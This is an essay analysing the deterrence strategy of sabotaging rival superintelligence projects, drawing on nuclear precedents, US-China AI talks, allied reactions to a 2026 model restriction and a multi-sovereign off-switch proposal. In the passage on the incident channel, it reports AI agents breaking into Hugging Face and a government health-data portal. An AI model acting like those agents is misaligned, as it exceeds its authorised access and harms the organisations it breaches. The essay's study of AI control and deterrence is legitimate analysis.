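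Stuxnet is the closest case to the sabotage of AI projects that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe, since it was covert, caused few if any casualties and did not lead to war. Researchers and journalists generally attribute it to the United States and Israel. It wrecked roughly a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant by changing their speed. Estimates of the delay to Iran's programme range from months to perhaps two years. Iran replaced the machines and went on to enrich far more uranium than before.

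Iran's enemies eventually turned to open force. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, air defences and senior officers on 13 June 2025, and killed several nuclear scientists. On 22 June the United States struck Natanz, Isfahan and the underground plant at Fordow, using its largest conventional bombs on the buried facilities. American intelligence initially estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later said the delay was up to two years. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to near weapons grade before the attack, and inspectors could not establish afterwards what had happened to it. Iran responded to the American strikes by firing missiles at an American base in Qatar, with advance warning, and the fighting stopped within days.

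The Iranian case supports MAIM's idea of an escalation ladder. Israel and the United States began with espionage, moved to covert sabotage and assassination, and turned to air strikes when those methods had failed to end the programme. But this escalation took more than fifteen years, and Iran still had no nuclear weapons when the air strikes began. A state trying to interrupt an intelligence recursion might have only months to take the same steps, against an opponent that could destroy it.

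Researchers disagree about how much such attacks delay programmes overall. In a study summarised by Carpenter and Grufman, Kreps and Fuhrmann conclude that strikes have worked better than sceptics claim but not as well as advocates claim, and that the results depended a good deal on whether the attack came in wartime or peacetime. Israel succeeded in Iraq and Syria partly because each country had put its most important work in one place. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought Iran would be much harder, since it had spread its programme over many sites, might have hidden others, and had enough trained people to rebuild.

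### When states held back

Officials in Washington expected China's first nuclear test, in October 1964. President Kennedy had feared it for years, partly because, according to Fuhrmann and Kreps, he believed China's ideological fervour would make it more aggressive once it had the bomb. His options included striking Chinese facilities with tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy key plants. The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed these deliberations in their article "Whether to 'Strangle the Baby in the Cradle'".

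Kennedy also sought Soviet help. In July 1963 his envoy Averell Harriman sounded out Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, about acting against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. By September 1964, Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers had agreed that they would rather see China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack to prevent it. Some officials had by then concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would change little, because the United States would remain overwhelmingly stronger and could deter its use. American leaders thus decided that they could tolerate a development they had dreaded, at least compared with another war in Asia. They could do so because China's bomb threatened neither the American deterrent nor the country's independence, whereas a Chinese superintelligence might threaten both.

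The Soviet Union faced an actual monopoly from 1945 to 1949, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs and had already used two. Stalin did not attack the American programme. He put enormous resources into a Soviet bomb, helped by spies inside the Manhattan Project, and in August 1949 his scientists tested a weapon closely modelled on the American plutonium design. It is hard to say how far he was willing to tolerate the monopoly and how far he had no choice, since Soviet bombers could not have destroyed plants in Tennessee and Washington State. The American monopoly was also weaker than a strategic monopoly on superintelligence would be, because the United States had few bombs in the early years and the Red Army could threaten Western Europe in return. Still, Stalin responded to a hostile monopoly by stealing and copying the technology, and China today is better placed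 to copy American AI than to destroy it safely.

Other governments went further towards an attack before giving up. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute, and Pakistan considered attacking Indian facilities in 1984. Fuhrmann thinks a raid on Kahuta might well have led to war. In 1988 the two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, which is nearly the opposite of what MAIM recommends.

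In 1994, the American defense secretary William Perry considered strikes on North Korea, and he later wrote that the government was "prepared to risk a war" to stop the North's nuclear programme. Negotiators then reached a deal under which North Korea froze the programme in return for reactors and other help. A supporter of MAIM could see this as deterrence leading to an agreement, which is how the standoff over superintelligence is meant to end. However, the deal collapsed within a decade, North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, and the United States has lived with a North Korean arsenal ever since.

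Many of these plans depended on help that never came. India hoped to work with Israel against Kahuta. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant, and after the Osirak raid Libya looked to Iraq and the Soviet Union for help against Israel's Dimona reactor. Fuhrmann reports that none of the governments the Soviet Union and Libya approached showed any enthusiasm. A rival's programme can therefore go ahead despite having several enemies, if the states that care enough to stop it are unable to and more capable states do not care enough to act.

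### Do great powers attack one another's programmes?

The hardest case for MAIM is an attack by one great power on another, such as a Chinese or Russian attack on an American project. The table lists the main nuclear cases in which both sides were great powers.

| Years | Possible attacker | Programme | Did the target have nuclear weapons? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–44 | Britain and the United States | Germany's | No | Repeated attacks during a general war |
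| 1945–49 | Soviet Union | United States' | Yes | Espionage and a Soviet bomb |
| 1950s | United States | Soviet Union's | Yes | Some Americans called for strikes, but the government made none |
| 1960–64 | United States | China's | No | Plans for strikes and sabotage, but no attack |
| 1969 | Soviet Union | China's | Yes | Serious consideration of strikes, but no attack |

The only attacks in the table took place in the Second World War, before anyone had a nuclear weapon. In 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border, and the Soviet Union might have been able to destroy China's small nuclear arsenal, but it did not try. A supporter of the intolerability assumption could reply that the Soviet Union came close to attacking, and that China's few bombs did not threaten Soviet survival. Both points are fair, but the Soviet Union was far stronger than China and already fighting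 it, so it is hard to imagine a more favourable moment for a preventive attack.

Some Americans in the early nuclear age wanted to attack the Soviet Union to preserve their country's lead. Secretary of State Dean Acheson publicly ruled out preventive war in June 1950, less than a year after the first Soviet test. In the four years before that test, the United States could have attacked Soviet nuclear sites without fear of nuclear retaliation, but it let its monopoly end.

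A weaker state once fired at the facilities of a nuclear-armed one. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq launched Scud missiles at Dimona, the centre of Israel's undeclared nuclear programme, but none landed near it. Iraq was already under heavy bombardment by the American-led coalition, so Saddam had less to lose from making another enemy than most leaders would. The attack shows that a nuclear arsenal does not always deter attacks on the programme behind it, but it is poor evidence that a great power at peace would attack a nuclear-armed rival's facilities.

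Five pairs of countries are too few to rule anything out, especially since none of them faced a technology that might make nuclear retaliation impossible. A government that expected to lose its deterrent within a year might take risks that Khrushchev and Johnson refused. But if the intolerability assumption is right, great powers will do something to each other that they have never openly done in the nuclear age. Its supporters have to show that superintelligence would frighten governments much more than the bomb did.

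### What Washington wants from its lead

The American government talks about AI as a contest it must win. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 contained more than 90 measures, most of them meant to speed up American AI. According to Common Dreams, a progressive opinion site, David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, justified the plan by saying that the United States had to win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power. That November, an executive order launched the Genesis Mission and compared it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project.

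The order was about using AI and government data to speed up scientific research. It did not set up a government project to build superintelligence for strategic dominance. The comparison does sound like the crash programme that the US-China commission had recommended a year earlier, and Common Dreams treats it as one. A Chinese official worried about an American monopoly could find the language alarming.

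On 13 September 2026, a reporter at President Trump's golf course in Ireland asked him whether the AI industry should slow down, as Anthropic's chief executive had urged the day before. Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and should stay ahead, because "Whoever wins AI wins". Vanguardia's *El jefe de los servicios de inteligencia chinos advierte* reported that the next day he attacked what he called a sick conspiracy against AI and datacentres, and said that only China was happy about it.

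Taken literally, Trump's remark is close to the belief about a decisive AI lead that MAIM depends on. But he made it to explain why he would not slow American companies down, and he did not say what winning would mean or what he would do if China were about to win. The remark is better evidence that he wants an American lead than that he would attack to prevent a Chinese one. Kluth writes in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* that Washington thinks it is slightly ahead and sees no reason to slow down, while Beijing thinks it cannot slow down without losing.

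The Trump administration's decisions on chips are harder to reconcile with a belief that Chinese superintelligence would be intolerable. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, a slow and legal way to hold a rival back. But in August 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell China some less powerful chips in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue.

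Officials argued that selling the chips to China would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. This is a reasonable commercial strategy if AI is an important industry in which the United States wants to keep its lead. If the government expected the chips to help China build something that could end American independence, no share of the revenue would make up for it. The sales suggest that the president either does not expect this soon or thinks the remaining American advantage is large enough, but we cannot infer from them what he would do if he changed his mind.

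### What China's security minister fears

On the same day as Trump's remark, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security and head of China's main civilian intelligence agency, published the fullest public statement of Chinese fears, an article on AI in the official magazine *China Cyberspace*. In Cowhig's (2026) translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen describes AI as the field in which countries now compete hardest over technology, and as a new front in great-power rivalry. He quotes Xi Jinping's instruction to keep the initiative in developing and governing AI.

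Chen named two American systems as dangers, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which are unusually good at finding flaws in software. He thought such tools had made cyberattacks so cheap and easy that they posed grave risks to China's critical information infrastructure. His other main worry was politics at home. According to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), he accused hostile forces of using AI to spread rumours and wage "cognitive warfare", and warned that this could directly threaten China's political system. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, gave the example of a fake video of Xi announcing something he never said.

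These fears of foreign AI are serious, but they mostly concern systems that already exist. When Chen wrote about monopoly, he was complaining about trade and dependence. He said leading countries might cite national security to impose technology controls, monopolise industry standards and keep their systems closed. He also thought that the side with better algorithms would take the initiative on the battlefield, and according to Shorouk News' *رئيس الاستخبارات الصينية يحذر*, he drew this lesson partly from the war between the United States and Iran. None of these fears amounts to a claim that an American superintelligence would cancel China's nuclear deterrent.

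Chen did not raise the other danger in the argument for MAIM, loss of control. Shorouk News notes that he did not discuss AI as a threat to human existence or any need to slow its development. Other Chinese officials may worry about loss of control more than the head of an intelligence agency does, and Beijing's agreement to talk about AI risks suggests that some do. But Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) reported that Beijing was at the time also urging the United States not to exaggerate the dangers of AI.

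Chen's remedies were tighter party supervision of AI and self-reliance in key technologies, including the advanced chips needed to train models. Chinese regulators had already discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell. The government's "AI Plus" programme is meant to spread AI through science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. China's response is closer to Stalin's than to Begin's, because it is trying to become strong enough that an American lead cannot hurt it much. It also wants to use AI widely whether or not anyone builds superintelligence.

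Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, told the *New York Times*, in an article carried by Infobae, that Chen had in effect drawn a red line before talks with the Americans. Gao meant that China would not trade away its control of data or its political security for an international safety agreement. A red line of the kind that MAIM needs would specify something the United States must not build, such as a fully automated research programme, and the response if it did, but Chen specified neither.

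### A dialogue on "super intelligence"

Less than two weeks after Chen's article, Trump and Xi met in Washington, and their governments announced regular talks on AI. They also agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House expected the two sides to meet by November.

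*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' official texts on their AI talks. The texts are nearly identical apart from the name they give the talks. In both, the governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits. Neither text commits them to limit what they build or mentions what would happen if one of them moved towards a monopoly. The White House's name for the talks, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", suggests more than this, but the White House uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind because Trump dislikes the older term. China's State Council calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

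The channel is meant for accidents and misunderstandings. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. OpenAI's agents had recently attacked the software platform Hugging Face, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health-data portal. Triolo pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thought that anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

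A channel like this could make MAIM less dangerous without either government endorsing it. If an American agent accidentally entered a Chinese datacentre during a badly designed test, Beijing might suspect a maiming attack, and a prompt explanation could prevent retaliation. The channel would be less useful after a real attack, since the saboteur could use it to claim that the damage was an accident. The two governments would need some way to check each other's explanations, which the September texts did not provide.

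By November the talks had produced little that outsiders could see. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling an American audience that Washington had started the work by establishing the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. He said they were still setting up the incident channel.

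Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit's modest results might be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allowed. VOA reported his view that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. If he is right, Beijing has little reason yet to choose between accepting an American monopoly and attacking to prevent one, so its restraint today would be weak evidence of what it would do if the gap became too wide to close.

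### Has any government threatened sabotage?

None of these statements, plans and agreements contains a threat to sabotage a superintelligence project. Hendrycks said in 2025 that China was not talking about such a strategy, and Chen's article contains no sign that China had adopted one by the following September. American officials talk about winning, and their main tools are investment and export controls. The strongest public threats against datacentres have come from people outside government, such as Yudkowsky, and from the papers that proposed and defended MAIM.

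This counts against the claim that MAIM already works as a deterrent, because a threat can hardly restrain a state that has not received it. Without a warning, an American president could only infer from China's interests and capabilities that it might sabotage a bid for superintelligence. A government might have issued a warning privately, and diplomats would have good reason to keep it secret. But a private warning could restrain a few informed officials without affecting the companies that build the systems.

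The public record is a weaker guide to what states are willing to do, since covert sabotage is supposed to leave no trace. If someone corrupted an American or Chinese training run, the company might never realise it, and if it did, it would have commercial reasons to say nothing. Its government might also stay silent to avoid pressure to retaliate. Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges for a year or more before outside security researchers found it in 2010, and neither government suspected of making it has officially admitted to it.

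## Which states would accept someone else's AI monopoly?

The United States and China are the countries most likely to build a superintelligence, so nearly every other government may have to decide whether to accept one it does not control. MAIM needs only one capable saboteur (reading C), so most of these governments could accept a monopoly without undermining the doctrine. Their attitudes still affect how many saboteurs a builder faces and whether it could form a coalition to support it.

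For MAIM's purposes, a government accepts a monopoly if it would not attack the AI project to prevent one. It might still object strongly, fund its own AI industry or look for other suppliers.

### What three theories predict

Scholars of international relations disagree about why states resist powerful countries. Kenneth Waltz set out the best-known version of balance-of-power theory in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No world government protects states from one another, so each has to worry about what a much stronger state could do to it, whatever that state intends today. Weaker states therefore tend to arm themselves or form alliances against the strongest. On this view, other states would resist even a well-meaning country with a superintelligence, because its good intentions might not last.

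In Stephen Walt's balance-of-threat theory, from *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), power is only part of what makes a country threatening. States also consider how near the country is, how well its forces could attack them and how aggressive it seems. The theory explains why Western Europe and Japan sided with the United States in the Cold War even though it was richer than the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union was closer to them and looked more hostile. Superintelligence might make distance matter less, since a cyberattack can cross an ocean instantly. Governments would then have to rely more on their judgement of the owner's intentions.

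William Wohlforth argued in "The Stability of a Unipolar World" (1999) that a large enough lead discourages resistance. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States was so far ahead in military, economic and technological power that challenging it would have been extremely expensive. An opposing alliance would have had to hold together for many years, and any member that armed quickly would have alarmed its neighbours long before it worried the United States. Wohlforth considered a narrow lead more dangerous because rivals can hope to overturn it.

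The table applies the three theories to an American bid for a superintelligence monopoly.

| State | Balance of power | Balance of threat | A large lead discourages resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ally | Resists by building its own AI and relying less on Washington | Accepts for as long as it trusts Washington | Accepts and bargains for access |
| Chinese partner | Resists alongside China | Resists if it thinks Washington is hostile to it | Resists while China might catch up, then seeks terms |
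| Non-aligned state | Leans towards the weaker side | Depends on its own quarrels with each power | Stays out of the contest and seeks access |
| Nuclear rival | Resists, and has the most means to do so | Resists strongly | Resists early, and gives up if the lead looks unbeatable |

If China were about to gain the monopoly, balance of threat would predict nearly the opposite response from the allies and partners, while the other two theories would predict much the same responses as they do for an American monopoly. Balance of threat also predicts different responses among non-aligned states. India, for example, would probably fear a Chinese monopoly more than an American one, because it has fought China over their border and has no comparable dispute with the United States.

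Resistance in these theories mostly means arming and forming alliances. A state that resists in this sense might never sabotage a datacentre.

No major alliance formed against the United States in the decade after the Soviet collapse. This counts against balance-of-power theory, although its defenders can reply that balancing takes time and point to the later partnership between China and Russia. Wohlforth's theory fits that decade better, but China and Russia kept their nuclear weapons throughout. They could therefore accept American superiority without leaving their survival to Washington, which would not be possible under a strategic monopoly.

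Wohlforth's argument also suggests that rivals have most reason to act while a lead is growing but they can still catch up. An intelligence recursion could make that period very short.

### Arguments for a monopoly by one's own side

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays urging the United States to reach superintelligence before China. He thought a lead of a year or two could be militarily decisive, perhaps even against nuclear weapons, and he feared that the Chinese Communist Party would use such power to make its rule permanent and extend it abroad. He also wanted the lead for safety, because a country well ahead of its rivals could spend some months making its AI controllable, whereas in a close race neither side would dare to pause.

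Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win, partly to head off a last-ditch attack on Western projects. Washington would leave China's internal affairs alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and Beijing would accept limits on dangerous uses. He expected China to agree because it would know that it had lost, which is roughly what Wohlforth's theory predicts. But China would have its strongest reason to attack just before that point, while the outcome was becoming clear and China could still change it.

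Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a coalition of democracies in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He saw no strong reason to think AI would favour democracy by itself, so he wanted democracies to be strong enough to set the terms. Under his "entente strategy", they would secure their supply of chips, scale up AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. They would use the resulting advantage, even if temporary, to gain military superiority, and would offer AI's benefits to countries that supported them. As more countries joined, the remaining opponents would do better to accept the offer than to compete.

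Hendrycks and Khoja quote Amodei's remark that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". That prospect gives members of the entente a reason to get ahead and countries outside it a reason to intervene early.

Amodei was still arguing for a coalition in June 2026, when he spoke at a closed lunch during the G7 summit in Évian, France. According to an unnamed CNBC source cited in PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), Amodei wanted the members to cooperate on access to the best models and trade chips among themselves while excluding China. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he urged the industry to slow down. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate globally.

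This is a change of emphasis from 2024, when he wanted democracies to scale up quickly. It does not mean he would now accept parity with China, let alone a Chinese lead. Democracies could slow down and still stay ahead, and by Aschenbrenner's reasoning a comfortable lead would make slowing down easier.

Aschenbrenner's essays and Amodei's 2024 strategy contradict reading A, on which every state rejects any monopoly, including its own. Both men wanted their own side to have a decisive advantage. Their views are consistent with reading B, because neither gave any reason to think that a government would tolerate a hostile monopoly, and much of their argument is based on fear of a Chinese one.

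Some people hold a view close to reading A. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argues in Persuasion that no country has an interest in anyone building superintelligence, itself included, because the system could overpower any government's security forces. He counts more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada who have warned of extinction and called for binding limits. But his argument persuades only those who expect people to lose control of the system. A government that trusted its own engineers to keep control could accept everything else Miotti says about the technology's power and want it more for that reason.

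Both plans for a friendly lead would also require America's allies to depend on AI mostly under American control, and that summer the allies learned what such dependence could be like.

### How allies reacted to the June 2026 restriction

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including its own employees, so the company had to switch the models off for every customer. Anthropic believed officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards against misuse. It disagreed with the order because the technique had turned up only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

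The order took away a tool that allies were already using. According to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*, about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, including France, Germany, Japan and India, had been using Mythos 5 to look for weaknesses in energy, water, healthcare and other systems.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded two days later that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be wrong to accept the situation without diversifying (Los Angeles Times, *Canada's Mark Carney says U.S. AI restrictions underscore risks of dependence*, 2026). He compared the situation to the 2008 financial crisis, in which firms that depended on one another failed together. He still described "a good flow of information" between Canadian and American officials (Erkul Dayanc, *Canadian premier warns AI export ban shows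 risks of reliance*, 2026).

European officials responded more sharply. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, a European Commission spokesman told reporters that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners and that the episode showed why Europe needed more technological independence. French President Emmanuel Macron welcomed Washington's recognition that advanced models could be dangerous but called the order "strictly nationalist". In Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026), he said he had pleaded for access and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation breaks down. Austria urged the European Union to explore hosting Anthropic, according to Abdullahi's *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions* (2026).

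At the same time, the allies bargained to regain access to American models. G7 delegations discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would admit approved countries or companies, partly to strengthen their cyber defences against China. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that European use of the best models served both sides and praised American efforts to make AI firms act responsibly, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Citing CNBC's unnamed sources, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that Canada was willing to let the United States lead such a coalition. But the summit ended without an agreement, and Clubic reports that Washington refused a request for a bilateral exemption.

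The Commerce Department first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (department letter, quoted by Fortune, 2026). The partners were American cybersecurity firms, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). On 30 June, the department lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that nobody outside knew what, if anything, Anthropic had changed to address the worry about foreign users.

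In this coverage, no allied government threatened to interfere with an American AI project. That fits balance-of-threat theory, since the allies were annoyed but did not treat the United States as an enemy. They also did not want to rely on American goodwill. Carney's talk of diversifying and Macron's promise of money for French AI are mild versions of what balance-of-power theory predicts, and Semafor's *US’ Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears* describes several countries working together to depend less on both Washington and Beijing.

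Europe may not be able to build an alternative. The Decoder quotes Gitta Kutyniok, a researcher in Munich, calling for an "Airbus moment", after the joint European company that challenged Boeing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks that Europe cannot produce competitors to Mythos or Fable. He would rather it secure access through contracts tied to datacentre investment and backed by credible trade threats, which is what Wohlforth's theory would predict for a country too far behind to compete. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* found many businesses still choosing American suppliers because their technology was better and ready sooner.

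Britain had a similar experience with the atomic bomb. Its scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, but in 1946 Congress ended nearly all nuclear cooperation with other countries. The British government built its own bomb rather than try to hinder the American programme. It tested the bomb in 1952 and regained close cooperation with Washington in 1958. Middle-sized countries may find it harder to do the same with AI, because the technology they would be trying to match keeps improving.

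The June episode provides less evidence about a superintelligence monopoly than the alarm at the time might suggest. The order lasted 18 days and covered two commercial products. Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models stayed available, and no state's nuclear deterrent was at stake. The allies also objected to having too little access to the models. None of the leaders quoted asked the United States to stop building them, which a government would want if it feared the technology more than being left out.

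There is less evidence about states outside the alliance. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, attended the summit as a guest and shared Macron's worry about a sudden cut-off. Clubic reports that he wanted democracies to have unrestricted access to advanced models so that they could protect critical infrastructure. China made a competing offer on the day of the AI lunch, when its foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for an AI cooperation organisation open to every country, according to Quartz (2026). A non-aligned government could use each offer to get better terms from the other side, but only while neither side had a monopoly.

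### What could change a government's mind

The most likely reason for an ally to turn against an American project is fear of losing control of the AI, which Hendrycks and Khoja expect even allies to share. Balance-of-threat theory can account for this fear. An ally might trust the American president completely and still not know what an uncontrolled AI would do, so it would have to judge the AI's intentions separately from the American government's.

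A frightened ally would have options short of sabotage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of those chips. Miotti mentions both firms to show that governments could enforce a ban on superintelligence, but the Dutch and Taiwanese governments, both small and friendly to the United States, could also use them to hinder an American project without attacking it. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before release, so British officials can learn about some dangers early and raise them in private. An ally with options like these would probably try them first, and might never go further.

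Sharing benefits could make a monopoly easier to accept, and Aschenbrenner and Amodei both rely on it, but the owner can take the benefits back. American officials can cut off foreign access to a model that runs in American datacentres, a power that some European lawmakers called a "kill switch", Sobhan reports. Macron argued that the United States would hurt itself by using it, because nobody would buy AI that could be cut off overnight. This is a good reason for restraint while American firms have competitors and need foreign customers, but a country with the only superintelligence might not need those customers or their goodwill.

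Sharing would be more durable if partners controlled something the owner could not take back. They could hold copies of the model or host datacentres essential to the project, as Röttger's contracts and Austria's proposal would do on a small scale. Copies in several countries would reassure allies more than any promise, but would also give thieves more places to steal the model from and would end the monopoly.

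A government's capacity to resist also matters, because a country that could not hurt the project has little choice but to accept it. Such acceptance doesn't show what the country wants, and it could end if the country acquired the means to resist. Jonas Geiping, a researcher in Tübingen quoted by The Decoder, points out that Europe lacks the large datacentres and electricity supply needed to build competing models. Sabotage requires much less. France, Britain and Israel all have capable intelligence services and nuclear weapons, so they could threaten a foreign AI project long before they could match it, though on present evidence they are among the states least likely to want to threaten an American one.

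### Giving more states the power to intervene

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS), a 2026 proposal, would extend MAIM beyond the great powers. An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most of the world's advanced computing power in a few monitored sites and supervise AI development there. Its structure would at first resemble that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four neighbours under a common authority in 1952. The proposal also includes multi-sovereign MAIM, which would let both the organisation and its member states stop dangerous work.

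The organisation would respond to a violation by restricting a member's access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power in general. Members could also act without it. A minority, perhaps 30%, could vote to trigger remote off-switches. As a last resort, a state with suitable weapons could strike a datacentre by itself, which is why the datacentres would be far from cities. Members could use the same powers against the organisation if someone took control of it.

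Requiring fewer members to agree before the off-switches can be used makes it easier to stop dangerous projects, but also harmless ones. Suppose there are ten members, each with an independent 5% chance in any year of wanting to halt a harmless project. If any one member could do so, the chance of a needless halt that year would be 40%. If three had to agree, it would be about 1%. Governments influence one another, so the true chance of three agreeing would be higher. The threshold also would not restrain a state that decided to use missiles.

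This arrangement would ease the free-rider problem among would-be saboteurs, because voting to turn off a machine under agreed rules is much less dangerous than attacking one. The proposal would also allocate computing power partly by population and need, a benefit to smaller countries that MAIM does not offer.

This end state would require far more governments to agree than MAIM would. Hendrycks and Khoja note that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty. Under MSADS, the United States and China would have to place most of their advanced chips under an organisation they did not control and let a minority of other countries switch the chips off. Governments that would not share Mythos with their allies for 18 days in June are far from accepting such an arrangement.

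The proposed route to that agreement relies on threats. France, Britain or another willing group would warn all AI powers that it might intervene if, for example, AI systems began to do much of the work of AI research outside a cooperative framework. The thresholds would stay somewhat vague, and the responses would escalate from trade restrictions to cyberattacks to missile strikes. The warnings would apply to allies too, so France might eventually have to threaten American datacentres.

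Only a few governments need to take part at this stage, but they would have to oppose a monopoly much more strongly than MAIM requires. MAIM works if China or Russia finds an American superintelligence intolerable. MSADS also depends on America's friends finding it intolerable, which brings it close to reading B. When Washington cut off French users in June, Macron responded with a plea and a budget promise. A superintelligence would alarm him more than the cutoff did, but he would also risk much more by threatening the United States than by complaining.

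The proposal's author accepts part of this objection and does not expect France to make such threats before AI systems do a substantial share of AI research. The author thinks there would still be time then, because the United States would probably need more than three to five years after reaching AGI to gain a decisive military advantage. That estimate is a guess, and it would be too long if recursive self-improvement were fast.

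If too few countries join, the author's second choice is for a US-led alliance of democracies to pool its computing power and researchers in one large project, and to pause when AI begins to automate AI research. This is close to the entente Amodei proposed in 2024, with a pause added. It would require the allies to accept an American lead and China not to attack the project.

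## Can rivals detect a bid for superintelligence and stop it in time?

To prevent a rival's monopoly, a government that finds it intolerable must notice the bid, have an attack that works, and have enough time left to use it. Deterrence also requires the rival to know beforehand what would provoke an attack. Leaders could accept everything Hendrycks and his co-authors say about the danger and still fail to meet one of these conditions.

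### What foreign intelligence can see

Hendrycks and colleagues write of the "relative ease" of spying on a rival's AI project and sabotaging it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the spying would be so easy. He finds MAIM compelling and wants to repair it, but considers the difficulty of spying its most serious weakness.

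Arnold grants that intelligence agencies should track a rival's chips, datacentres, total computing power and energy supply. A big AI project can hardly hide all of these. But they reveal much more about how much computing power a rival has than about how the rival uses it. AI also improves through better algorithms, new architectures (the basic designs of AI models) and ways of learning more from the same data. A team could make such an advance on machines it already owns, with no visible change outside the building.

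His example is DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. It took far less money and hardware to develop than the leading American models, which its developers credited partly to better algorithms. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. The case shows that an agency counting chips can badly underestimate a competitor. It is weaker evidence that a country could reach superintelligence without huge computing power, because DeepSeek was catching up with existing models and had not surpassed them.

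An agency would also have many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American companies and laboratories developing the most advanced models, some spread over several sites, and more in allied countries. He thinks China has the easier task, since American companies guard their secrets poorly and the Chinese government faces fewer limits when hunting spies at home. Chinese companies often publish their models, which helps the Americans, but they can choose what to publish. If Arnold is right, the threat of sabotage might restrain an American project more reliably than a Chinese one.

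Published models may also become a worse guide as AI gets better at AI research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on what companies would do with models that could speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep them to themselves and a fifth expected a public release. Others thought that leaks, boasting and the need for revenue would bring such models into the open. The sample was not random, since most of the 182 researchers invited did not take part.

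Spying can make matters worse because, as Arnold points out, a spy who learns how far a rival has got may also learn how to catch up, so the rival cannot tell monitoring from theft. MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage, but a state that expects sabotage has good reason to tighten its secrecy and spread false reports that it is behind, which hides the progress its rivals need to see.

### False alarms and missed bids

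A government with poor information can mistakenly attack a harmless project or miss a real bid for superintelligence. In Arnold's example of the first mistake, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and attacks what turns out to be a nationwide cloud-computing service. In his example of the second, American spies overlook a powerful new architecture, and China reaches superintelligence first.

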